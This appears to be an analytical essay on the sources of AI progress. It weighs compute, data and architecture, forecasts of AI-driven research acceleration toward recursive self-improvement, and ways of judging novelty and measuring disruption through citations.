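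As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests this split:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, so the check shows only that the categories can account for it. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and raised the estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5× to 10× after commenters listed techniques missing from the first version. Byrnes also expects a different paradigm to replace language models, perhaps very suddenly. One can therefore attribute recent progress to small changes and still expect a breakthrough.

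### The hardware lottery

On this view, AlexNet mattered because a known kind of network could now be trained on a large set of labeled photographs, using processors that were fast enough. Convolutional networks trained by gradient descent were more than 20 years old by then, but the data and processors needed to show their value were new. The transformer likewise mattered because it used GPUs efficiently.

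Hooker (2020) calls this pattern the hardware lottery. An idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that loses may look like a failure for years. Hooker adds that specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue unconventional ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this warning to chips optimized for transformers. Such chips could lead researchers to neglect designs such as text diffusion, where a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token.

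The hardware lottery is the idea that a design can win because it suits the available chips. It supports this view by making AlexNet and the transformer look less special. LeCun and Tworek could also use it to argue that a better architecture might already exist and look bad only because today's chips run it slowly.

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* says it is "not crazy" to argue that the mechanisms behind deep networks, transformer language models, training on human feedback and reasoning models all existed by the 1990s. That claim is defensible only if "mechanism" means something as broad as supervised learning or reinforcement learning, since Bahdanau's form of attention dates from 2014 and ResNet from 2015.

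### Giving a recurrent network the same data and compute

If architecture hardly mattered, a recurrent network would do as well as a transformer with the same data and compute. It would be evidence against this view if the recurrent network did worse, and stronger evidence if the gap widened as compute grew.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count heavily, for now, against the idea that any architecture would have been good enough. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an easier loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. The researchers counted arithmetic operations, not hours, so the LSTM's slow, one-token-at-a-time processing cannot explain the gap. The transformer also learned more from each operation. The experiments were small, however, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

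A weaker claim survives this. In a 2023 blog post, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker reported that models with enough weights and training time converge to nearly the same result if they learn from the same data. Large convolutional image generators, for instance, ended up producing the same images as transformer-based ones. If Betker is right, the architecture affects how much compute a model needs more than the result it eventually reaches. But compute costs money, so a model that needs 29 times as much may never be trained long enough to reach that result.

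Supporters can also reply that the transformer was only one of several designs that could have used GPUs well. Apple researchers have since found a way to train even LSTMs in parallel. With f as the network's update rule and x as the tokens, the hidden states form a chain:

h₁ = f(0, x₁), h₂ = f(h₁, x₂), h₃ = f(h₂, x₃), …

In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) treat these as one system of equations. Their program guesses all the hidden states at once, measures how far each guess is from satisfying its equation, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of correction were enough. The number of sequential steps in a round grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes about 10 steps per round instead of 1,024 in total.

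With 7 billion weights and the same training data, their LSTM reached a log-perplexity of 2.21, slightly better than the transformer's 2.26. It did better on some reasoning and knowledge tests and worse on others. However, the network differed greatly from the LSTM of 1997. To reduce the computation needed for the corrections, the team simplified it so that each number in the hidden state no longer mixes with the others inside the recurrent layer. They then used that layer in place of attention in a transformer, and added parts from Mamba.

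*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, between transformers built like Llama 2 and the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can train in parallel. Across 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights, the xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute. It needs less compute to combine information across tokens, so the same budget can train a larger model. The team has a stake in the result because it includes Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and people who work for a company that develops the xLSTM.

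A similar comparison in image recognition has produced conflicting results. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers needed 2 to 4 times less compute than ResNets for the same performance. But *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) found that convolutional networks trained on about 4 billion images did as well as vision transformers trained with comparable compute. Even if the earlier result is right, the advantage is modest, because at its recent growth rate, training compute increases by that much in six months to a year.

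The evidence fits a moderate version of the view. Several architectures could probably have supported today's models, but the LSTM as people used it before 2017 was not one of them. Supporters still have to explain why the alternatives came later. The xLSTM and the parallel LSTM both appeared years after the transformer and used much of its structure, so we cannot conclude from them that researchers would have found an equally good design without it.

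### What happens when the inputs slow down

On this view, forecasting AI mostly means forecasting its inputs. If the growth of training compute slowed from about fourfold a year to twofold, a hundredfold increase would take 6.6 years instead of 3.3. Gundlach and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress would slow too, because much of the transformer's measured advantage appears only as the compute budget grows.

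Data could run short sooner. The forum post *most algorithmic progress is data progress linkpost*, which introduces Millidge's essay, predicts that developers will run out between 2028 and 2031, and that progress will slow unless AGI has arrived by then. Patel and Han note that most datasets they tested are selections from the same web scrapes, and that selection can improve a fixed stock only so far. They have no particular reason to think synthetic data won't fill the gap, but they did not test it.

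Developers may also be able to get more from the text they have. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how best to train on a fixed amount of text when compute is unlimited. They repeated the text, used stronger safeguards against memorization, made the models larger and averaged the predictions of several. They estimated that, at 200 million tokens, this recipe could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. If that holds at much larger scales, more compute could replace some of the missing text.

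Skarupke's many small improvements are less vulnerable to any single shortage, because researchers can work in other directions when one is exhausted. The improvements still depend on people to think of them and on compute to test them. Faster progress would be hard to explain on this view if compute, data and research effort kept growing at the same rate. Anthropic's pace, which METR estimates has roughly doubled, could be such a case, unless AI systems now do enough of the research to count as an input themselves.

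## The view that AI is now speeding up its own development

If AI systems do much of AI research, a company's research effort no longer depends on how many people it can hire. Better models do more of the research, which leads to still better models, and progress speeds up. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday.

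The agents are also succeeding more often. OpenAI estimates that the share of tasks they finished without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. People still decide which ideas to pursue, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these measures.

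Most of that work is routine, and routine work alone would not answer Sutskever's complaint that the field is short of ideas. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (虎嗅网, 2026) gives two examples that suggest AI can contribute ideas too. During pretraining research for GPT-6.2 Astra, one OpenAI researcher credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another had an idea for an algorithm that worked only after Codex suggested a change. These are anecdotes, but if such cases become common, progress will no longer be limited by the ideas humans come up with. Agents could test thousands of small changes of the kind Skarupke describes. They could also try the unlikely designs that, according to Tworek, no researcher at a large company wants to risk a job on.

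According to 虎嗅网, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is already intelligent enough to automate AI research, because most researchers would admit that the research demands less raw intelligence than the proof. He says models still lack know-how, engineering pipelines and experiments. That is a large exception, because most objections to this view are about experiments.

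### Pachocki's forecast for 2027

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models and argued that progress on this measure is the key to understanding AI's advances. The essay also contains a forecast, which 虎嗅网 summarizes. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When log-perplexity on its own test data fell to about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in staff message threads. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could see a similar "avalanche" around 2027, once AI takes a real part in research on pretraining algorithms.

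自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that one unreleased model has reached 0.732. Pachocki expects that models might gain another set of transformative abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, though nobody knows which abilities. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate the recent rate of decline at about 0.156 a year. At that rate, the figure would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and reach 0.68 about a month and a half later.

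The forecast rests on an analogy with one field, mathematics. A computer can score results in both mathematics and pretraining research, by checking whether a proof is correct or measuring whether a new training method lowers log-perplexity. But checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a training method requires a training run, and a small run can mislead. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the compute budget, so an agent that tested it only at a tiny scale would have underrated it.

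Pachocki's essay calls for developers to agree on common limits, because methods for understanding and monitoring AI may not keep up with such a burst in AI development.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra argues from this estimate that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two.

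The reason is that researchers supply only part of the progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so in logarithms the growth rates add up. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and a the growth rate of efficiency. Total growth is c + a. If the total doubles and c stays the same, efficiency has to supply the whole increase:

new a = 2(c + a) − c = 2a + c

new a / old a = 2 + c/a

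If c and a are equal, efficiency has to grow 3 times as fast as before to double the pace. If c is half of a, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, effective compute grows 40-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for 1,600-fold growth. Compute still grows fourfold, so efficiency has to grow 400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 2.6 times as fast as tenfold growth.

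Cotra first estimates the factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

Labor, in turn, is only one of the things that produce efficiency gains. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives the two inputs equal weight:

rate of efficiency gains ∝ labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

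With experiment compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes 4 times the labor and tripling it takes 9 times, so labor must have sped up by a factor of about 4 to 9.

That range is for the moment when the faster pace begins. Sustaining the pace takes a larger speed-up, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose that labor previously had to double each year to keep progress steady, and hiring just kept up. If efficiency gains then come twice as fast, the labor needed quadruples each year while hiring still only doubles it. The speed-up from AI therefore has to double each year, from 4 at the start to 8 a year later. These numbers are only an illustration, but the same reasoning leads Cotra from 4–9 to "maybe" 10 for today.

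Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up by a factor of about 12. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. The match is modest support, because such a loose estimate would have fitted many other figures and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

A tenfold speed-up would also take more than ten times as many researchers, since researchers have to coordinate and some of their work overlaps. Cotra means something closer to each researcher having ten days to work for every calendar day, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

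### How the speed-up could compound

The speed-up described so far could be a one-time increase in pace. The pace would keep rising if better models sped up labor by more than ideas became harder to find. In the formula above, if the next models raised the labor speed-up from 10 to 40 and ideas got no harder to find, the pace of efficiency gains would double, since √(40/10) = 2. If the same progress also came to need four times as much labor, the pace would not change, and if it needed more than that, progress would slow despite the 40-fold labor speed-up.

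Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked through several extrapolations for one milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. From METR's figures, they estimate that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

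| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research judgment, in a straight line | By the end of 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods do not assume further compounding, which makes them harder to dismiss. But all four depend on figures from one company, Anthropic, so they are not independent. If something other than AI caused much of Anthropic's speed-up, all four would give later dates. In their overall judgment, Lifland and colleagues all expect the milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

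Patel (2026) describes a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects it by 2030, because automating AI research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

### If ideas get harder faster than AI gets better

The writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he disputes that the gains compound. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

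A simple calculation shows what that would mean. Suppose that each unit of progress improves the AI enough to produce s further units. An initial gain of 1 then grows to

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

as long as s is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, s is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total comes to between 1.11 and 1.25. AI would then add 11% to 25% to whatever progress came from elsewhere, and the process would not run away.

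Naam argues, in part, that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades only because the industry kept adding researchers.

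Cotra's argument already includes this effect, which is why the estimate for today is higher than the one for the start. If ideas are harder to find than Cotra assumes, the factor of 10 would rise, but this would not cast doubt on the doubling. It would change the forecast, though, because the required speed-up would climb every month, and the pace would fall back as soon as the models stopped improving fast enough to supply it. So one can accept Cotra's figure for today and still agree with Naam about next year.

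People who expect compounding reply that AI labor can grow much faster than a human workforce. The chip industry took decades to multiply its researchers by 18, while the staff estimates at Anthropic imply a 12-fold increase in effective labor within a few years. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although outsiders cannot check this because of Anthropic's redactions.

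Naam wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR published its estimate in November. If METR is right, that part of Naam's case is out of date. He could still be right about the rest, since a company might speed up sharply once, when its staff start using good agents, and then stay at the new pace. A year of data from one company is hardly enough to tell a one-time jump from the start of a runaway process.

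### Experiments that faster thinking cannot replace

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, replied to Cotra's post the day after it appeared. O'Shei argued that agents can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but running it still requires cluster time, electricity and clean data, so faster labor mostly lengthens the queue for hardware.

This objection challenges the equal weights in Cotra's formula. If experiments matter more than labor, a larger speed-up in labor is needed to explain the same doubling. With a weight of 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for compute, tripling the rate of efficiency gains takes 3^(1/0.3), or about 39, times the labor. Nobody at Anthropic reports a speed-up anywhere near that large, so either labor matters more than these weights imply, or something besides faster labor contributed to the doubling.

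More compute for experiments is an obvious possible explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become much faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Using weights that Ryan Greenblatt had proposed, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if experiment compute grew in proportion to labor. The exact weights matter little here, because tripling both inputs triples the rate of progress as long as the weights add up to 1.

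Another problem is that past measurements of efficiency partly reflect growth in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses results from Gundlach and colleagues to compare progress with and without that growth. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured along the actual growth in compute, but about every 13 months when measured at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Roughly half of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore needed larger training runs as well as better ideas.

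If that half belongs with compute, Cotra's first step changes. With c and a each equal to 1, growth that depends on compute is 1.5 and growth from research alone is 0.5. To double the total from 2 to 4 without faster growth in compute, growth from research alone has to rise fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.5.

The table gives the result of each change for the case where c and a were equal. It shows the speed-up needed at the start, before ideas get harder.

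| Assumption | Speed-up of efficiency gains | Speed-up of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute | 3 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute | 3 | 7.4 |
| Weights of 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for compute | 3 | 39 |
| Experiment compute speeds up as much as labor | 3 | 3 |
| Half of past efficiency gains needed growing compute | 5 | 25 |

Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore sensitive to assumptions that nobody outside the company can check. Allowing for growth in experiment compute lowers the figure the most. Such growth would also make the speed-up less remarkable, because part of it would have come from spending more money.

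The formula may overstate how much extra labor helps, because it assumes that enough labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. If every idea needs a test of a certain size and the cluster is full, extra labor adds nothing. AI labor also uses chips that the company could have used for experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

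One answer is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If one idea in 20 works and an agent can narrow the 20 to five that include it, the same cluster produces four times as many successes. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* lists expensive experiments, diminishing returns and the need to retrain each new model as possible bottlenecks, and argues that none of them is decisive. That seems reasonable for each bottleneck alone, but several moderate ones could still add up to a large slowdown.

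### Small changes or large ones

Whether AI can find large changes as well as small ones is still unsettled. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at engineering large GPU clusters within a few years. This would make experiments far easier, Lambert writes, but it would not make the models "dramatically different in nature." Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test.

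The distinction matters most if compute stops growing. According to Forethought, nearly all of the efficiency gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOPs came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Without that change, the doubling time would be far longer than 13 months. Agents that only found small improvements faster would then have only small gains to compound, and an intelligence explosion on existing chips would need them to find another change as large as the transformer. However, Forethought suggests that larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible and easier to notice, so there could be more left to find at today's scale than there was at 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

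## How novelty is judged

Whether AI agents can find another change as large as the transformer depends partly on what would count as one. People who argue about whether a design is new usually apply one of four tests, often without saying which:

1. New parts: the design has an important component that nobody had published before.
2. New combination: nobody had put these parts together, or nobody had left out a part that others thought necessary.
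3. New ability: the design does something earlier designs could not do, or gains more from extra compute.
4. Later influence: other researchers built on the design and stopped using what came before it.

AlexNet and the transformer do well on some of these tests and poorly on others.

| Test | AlexNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| New parts | Mostly fails, since its new parts were minor and its successors soon dropped most of them | Partly passes, since multiple heads and scaled scores were new but attention was not |
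| New combination | Weak pass, as a much larger LeNet with ReLU and dropout | Clear pass, because it left out recurrence |
| New ability | Passes, with far fewer errors on photographs in 1,000 categories | Passes, but the full advantage became clear only later |
| Later influence | Passes | Passes |

The transformer's best claim to novelty in 2017 was, in the words of Vaswani and colleagues' abstract, "dispensing with recurrence and convolutions entirely." This added no component, but it went against common practice. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) had a language model read the abstracts of papers on language processing. About 61% of those from early 2016 took recurrence for granted, excluding papers where the question didn't apply. But convolutional translation systems and Parikh's small attention model had dropped recurrence before the transformer did.

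The result of the ability test can change over time. In 2017, the transformer's lead in translation was only an improvement in degree. Eight years later, Gundlach and colleagues presented evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

### How finely to divide a design

The parts test also depends on what counts as a part. The transformer's attention can be divided into four parts: a content-weighted average, its use within a single sequence, multiple heads, and the division by √d. Earlier papers had the first two, so by this count half of it was new. Counted as a single part, it was entirely new, because nobody had published that exact formula.

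Both ways of counting become absurd at the extremes. Every network consists of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, so at the finest level no network has ever been new. At the coarsest level, where the whole network is one part, changing the number of attention heads from eight to nine would make a new design.

A sensible compromise is to count each piece that engineers replace separately as one part, as when they swapped ReLU for SwiGLU. This rule doesn't settle whether attention is one part or several, because designers of hybrid models replace a whole attention layer at once, while grouped-query attention changes only how heads share their keys and values.

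### DanNet

Before AlexNet, another convolutional network had won image contests with the help of GPUs. In 2011, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, reported error rates of 0.35% on handwritten digits and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their network, later known as DanNet after Dan Cireşan, came from the Swiss laboratory of Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of the LSTM.

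Schmidhuber's page *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* lists four contests that DanNet won before AlexNet's victory:

- Chinese handwriting, in May 2011
- traffic signs, in August 2011
- image segmentation, in March 2012
- finding objects in large images, in September 2012

In SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), he said that DanNet "triggered the deep convolutional network (CNN) revolution."

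DanNet has a strong claim to novelty under the combination test. It was a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent on GPUs, and it beat other methods in public competitions more than a year before AlexNet did. AlexNet added ReLU and dropout, but both had appeared in earlier papers, some by members of the AlexNet team.

DanNet also has a claim to new abilities. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber wrote in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (February 2012) that their networks could match human performance on handwritten digits and traffic signs, which traditional methods could not. AlexNet's task was harder in other ways, with 1,000 categories and inputs that each held 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. Many researchers who doubted that neural networks would work on ordinary photographs could dismiss a result on digits but not one on ImageNet.

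"Triggered" is a claim about influence, which contest dates cannot prove. Krizhevsky and his co-authors cited the 2011 network, so they knew of it, but the citation doesn't show whether they would have built AlexNet without it.

DanNet had predecessors too. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, calls AlexNet the canonical example, then points to DanNet and to less flexible GPU versions from 2006, 2009 and 2010. Anyone who credits DanNet over AlexNet because it came earlier needs a reason not to credit those earlier versions instead. DanNet's contest wins are a reasonable one, but they fall under the ability test rather than the parts test.

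### Fast weights

Schmidhuber also has a claim to credit for the transformer. In the early 1990s he published work on "fast weights," a design that uses two networks. The slow network learns by gradient descent. For each new input, it produces two lists of numbers and uses them to change the weights of the fast network, which therefore serves as a short-term memory.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention without softmax does the same thing. If each value v counts in proportion to the match between its key k and the query q, the output at position i, summed over all positions j up to i, is

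yᵢ = Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · qᵢ) = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qᵢ = Wᵢqᵢ
Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ

The top line shows the rearrangement behind linear attention, and the bottom line shows the fast-weight update, in which each token adds the products of its value and key to the matrix W. The two lists that the slow network produced in 1991 correspond to today's values and keys.

The algebra is correct, but it leaves out parts of the 2017 transformer, most importantly softmax. Without softmax, a token with a match of 8 counts eight times as much as a token with a match of 1. With softmax, it counts e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much, so attention can pick out one token and nearly ignore the rest. Softmax also prevents the rearrangement, so the 2017 model has to keep every key and value, while the fast-weight matrix has a fixed size. Schlag and colleagues point out that the matrix cannot hold more associations without interference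 than a key has numbers, which would be 64 for a head of the 2017 transformer.

The 1991 version differed in two smaller ways. It used the input as the query without first transforming it with a learned matrix, and it could apply an activation function to W after each update, which would rule out the parallel training that made the transformer attractive. The equivalence also doesn't cover the transformer's multiple heads, residual connections and other components.

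Schmidhuber has a stake in this comparison because the early work was his. But others had noticed the link before the transformer existed. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others with showing that attention without normalization is equivalent to the fast weights of the 1990s.

Fast weights are closer to some 2026 models than to the original transformer. In the same 2021 paper, Schlag and colleagues replaced the plain addition in W with the delta rule, which Kimi K3's recurrent layers also use. If K3 counts as a new architecture because it moves information between tokens differently, much of that difference goes back to 1991.

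Parts of the fast-weights idea are older still. Schlag and colleagues trace memories that store associations as products of two lists of numbers back to the 1940s and 1960s. They argue that the new step in 1991 was having a network learn what to store, whereas earlier designers had fixed the rule by hand. That distinction is fair, but defenders of the transformer make the same kind of distinction when they point to softmax and parallel training.

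### What reviewers wrote in 2017

The conference that accepted the transformer paper, now called NeurIPS, published the paper's three reviews. They are useful because the reviewers could not know about GPT, BERT or ChatGPT.

One reviewer of "Attention Is All You Need" wrote that "none of the underlying techniques here are strikingly novel in themselves." But the reviewer called the combination, and the details that made it work as well as an LSTM, a major achievement, and expected it to affect language processing almost immediately. The reviewer had spent a lot of time rebuilding the system and reported that the learning-rate schedule seemed to matter a great deal.

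Another reviewer praised "an entirely novel architecture without recurrence or convolutions." The third commented on the clear writing, the results and the useful practical hints, but did not discuss originality.

The two reviewers who discussed originality did not really disagree. One judged the parts and then their combination, while the other judged what the design removed. Both recognized that the design was different and recommended it without requiring a new part. The second reviewer also asked for evidence that short paths between distant words helped with long sentences, which was one of the main arguments for the design and was still untested at the time of review.

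The conference has since taken a similar position in its guidelines for reviewers. Reviewers are asked to consider whether a paper combines known techniques in a new way, and originality does not require an entirely new method. The transformer is clearly original by that standard, and so are AlexNet, DanNet and most of the hybrids. The standard is suitable for accepting papers, but so many designs meet it that it cannot identify the few that start a new period.

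### Hindsight

The first reviewer of "Attention Is All You Need" noted that the paper was already widely discussed in the community and that many people were trying to replicate it. So even in 2017, the judgment was not based only on the design. Today it is much harder to separate the design from what followed. We remember the removal of recurrence as bold because it worked. Researchers have presumably removed other supposedly necessary parts many times, gotten worse results and not published them.

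Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried to detect the shift without hindsight. They set their thresholds in advance and required the language model that read the abstracts to quote the words supporting each judgment. One of their signals crossed its threshold in the first quarter of 2016, five quarters before the transformer paper.

The signal that Ustyuzhanin and colleagues present as an early warning measured the share of papers that relied on recurrence, and it crossed its threshold because that share was unusually high. The signals for papers that disputed recurrence or reported its limits never crossed their thresholds. Someone watching in 2016 would probably have concluded that recurrent networks were winning. The signal looks like a warning only to someone who knows that recurrent networks then fell from 43% of the papers in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while transformers rose from 0% to 47%.

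### Measuring influence with citations

Citations offer a way to apply the influence test without asking for opinions. The best-known measure of this type is the disruption index, also called the CD index. To compute it for one paper, count three groups of later papers:

- F, those that cite the paper but none of its references
- B, those that cite both the paper and at least one of its references
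- R, those that cite at least one of its references but not the paper

The index is then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If the counts are 6, 2 and 2, the index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. It runs from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that later authors treat the paper as a replacement for the work it drew on, while a negative score suggests that they continue to cite both. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, compare two papers that led to Nobel Prizes. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which applied existing theorems to develop a method for calculating the structure of electrons, scores −0.22.

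The index does badly on the shift from recurrent networks to transformers, the case that matters most here. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues computed it for language papers from those years, and it stayed near zero throughout. Bahdanau's attention paper scored 0.10 and BERT scored −0.06. The researchers could not score the transformer paper because OpenAlex, the database they used, splits that paper's record.

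Famous references are one likely reason for low scores. The transformer paper cites ResNet, as do a huge number of image recognition papers that have nothing to do with translation. Those that do not cite the transformer paper count toward R. If R in the example above were 92 instead of 2, the index would drop from 0.4 to 0.04, even with no change in what anyone thought of the paper. Famous references cannot be the whole explanation, because Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also tried a version of the index without R, and it stayed near zero.

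BERT's score also conflicts with how people describe it. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the instructions for labeling papers as disruptive or not give both the transformer and BERT as prime examples of disruption. They also distinguish disruption from novelty, quality and number of citations.

### Does the disruption index measure anything useful?

There is some evidence that the disruption index agrees with scholars' judgments. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) describes a survey in which 20 scholars named disruptive and consolidating papers in their own fields. The papers they called disruptive had an average score of 0.21, which is in the top 1%, while the consolidating ones averaged −0.011.

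The disruption index can also detect what other measures miss. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) examines Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which laid the foundations of computer science. A measure based on unusual combinations of earlier work classes Turing's paper as conventional, but its disruption score is 0.71. The combination test and the influence test can therefore give different results even when a computer applies both.

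There are serious objections to the disruption index. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that an obscure paper can score 0.33 based on only three later papers, two of which cite it alone. In their data, the countries with the largest shares of papers with positive scores were Iraq, with 57.5%, and Nigeria, with 56%. China's share was 26.9%. They suggest that authors in small research systems may simply cite differently.

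Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, tested eight versions of the disruption index on 10.7 million papers. They measured how often each version ranked a randomly chosen honored paper, such as one linked to a Nobel Prize, above a randomly chosen other paper. The original index did so 47% of the time on average, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, while a plain citation count did so 95% of the time. For the 35 papers linked to the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, the figures were 63% for the index and 83% for citation counts.

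That comparison favors citation counts, because prizes also go to work that builds on older theory, such as Kohn and Sham's. But that bias is not enough to defend an index of breakthroughs that does worse than chance on average.

Part of the trouble may be that the index mixes two kinds of influence. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) separates work that others build on from work that others use as a finished component. In its example, the transformer paper by Vaswani and colleagues cites the LSTM and many of its extensions as background to its own design, but mentions layer normalization only briefly, as a component. Fang and Evans found that about 74% of the citations that raise a paper's disruption score are more like the one to layer normalization. A paper can therefore score well because it supplied a useful component, without replacing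 anything.

### The claim that science is becoming less disruptive

Park, Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. In their main set of papers, the average score fell by 92% to 100% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. In the social sciences, it fell from 0.52 to 0.04. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, so the average fell largely because the number of other papers grew. If this is right, AI would need unusual luck or unusual methods to keep producing breakthroughs.

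Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, replied that errors in the data produce the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the formula gives F/F = 1, the highest possible score. Such records were more common for older papers. Because of a fault in the plotting software, Park's charts of the distribution left out almost a million papers with a score of 1, although the averages included them. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have some. When they removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared, and the same happened in a separate set of 1.7 million computer science papers.

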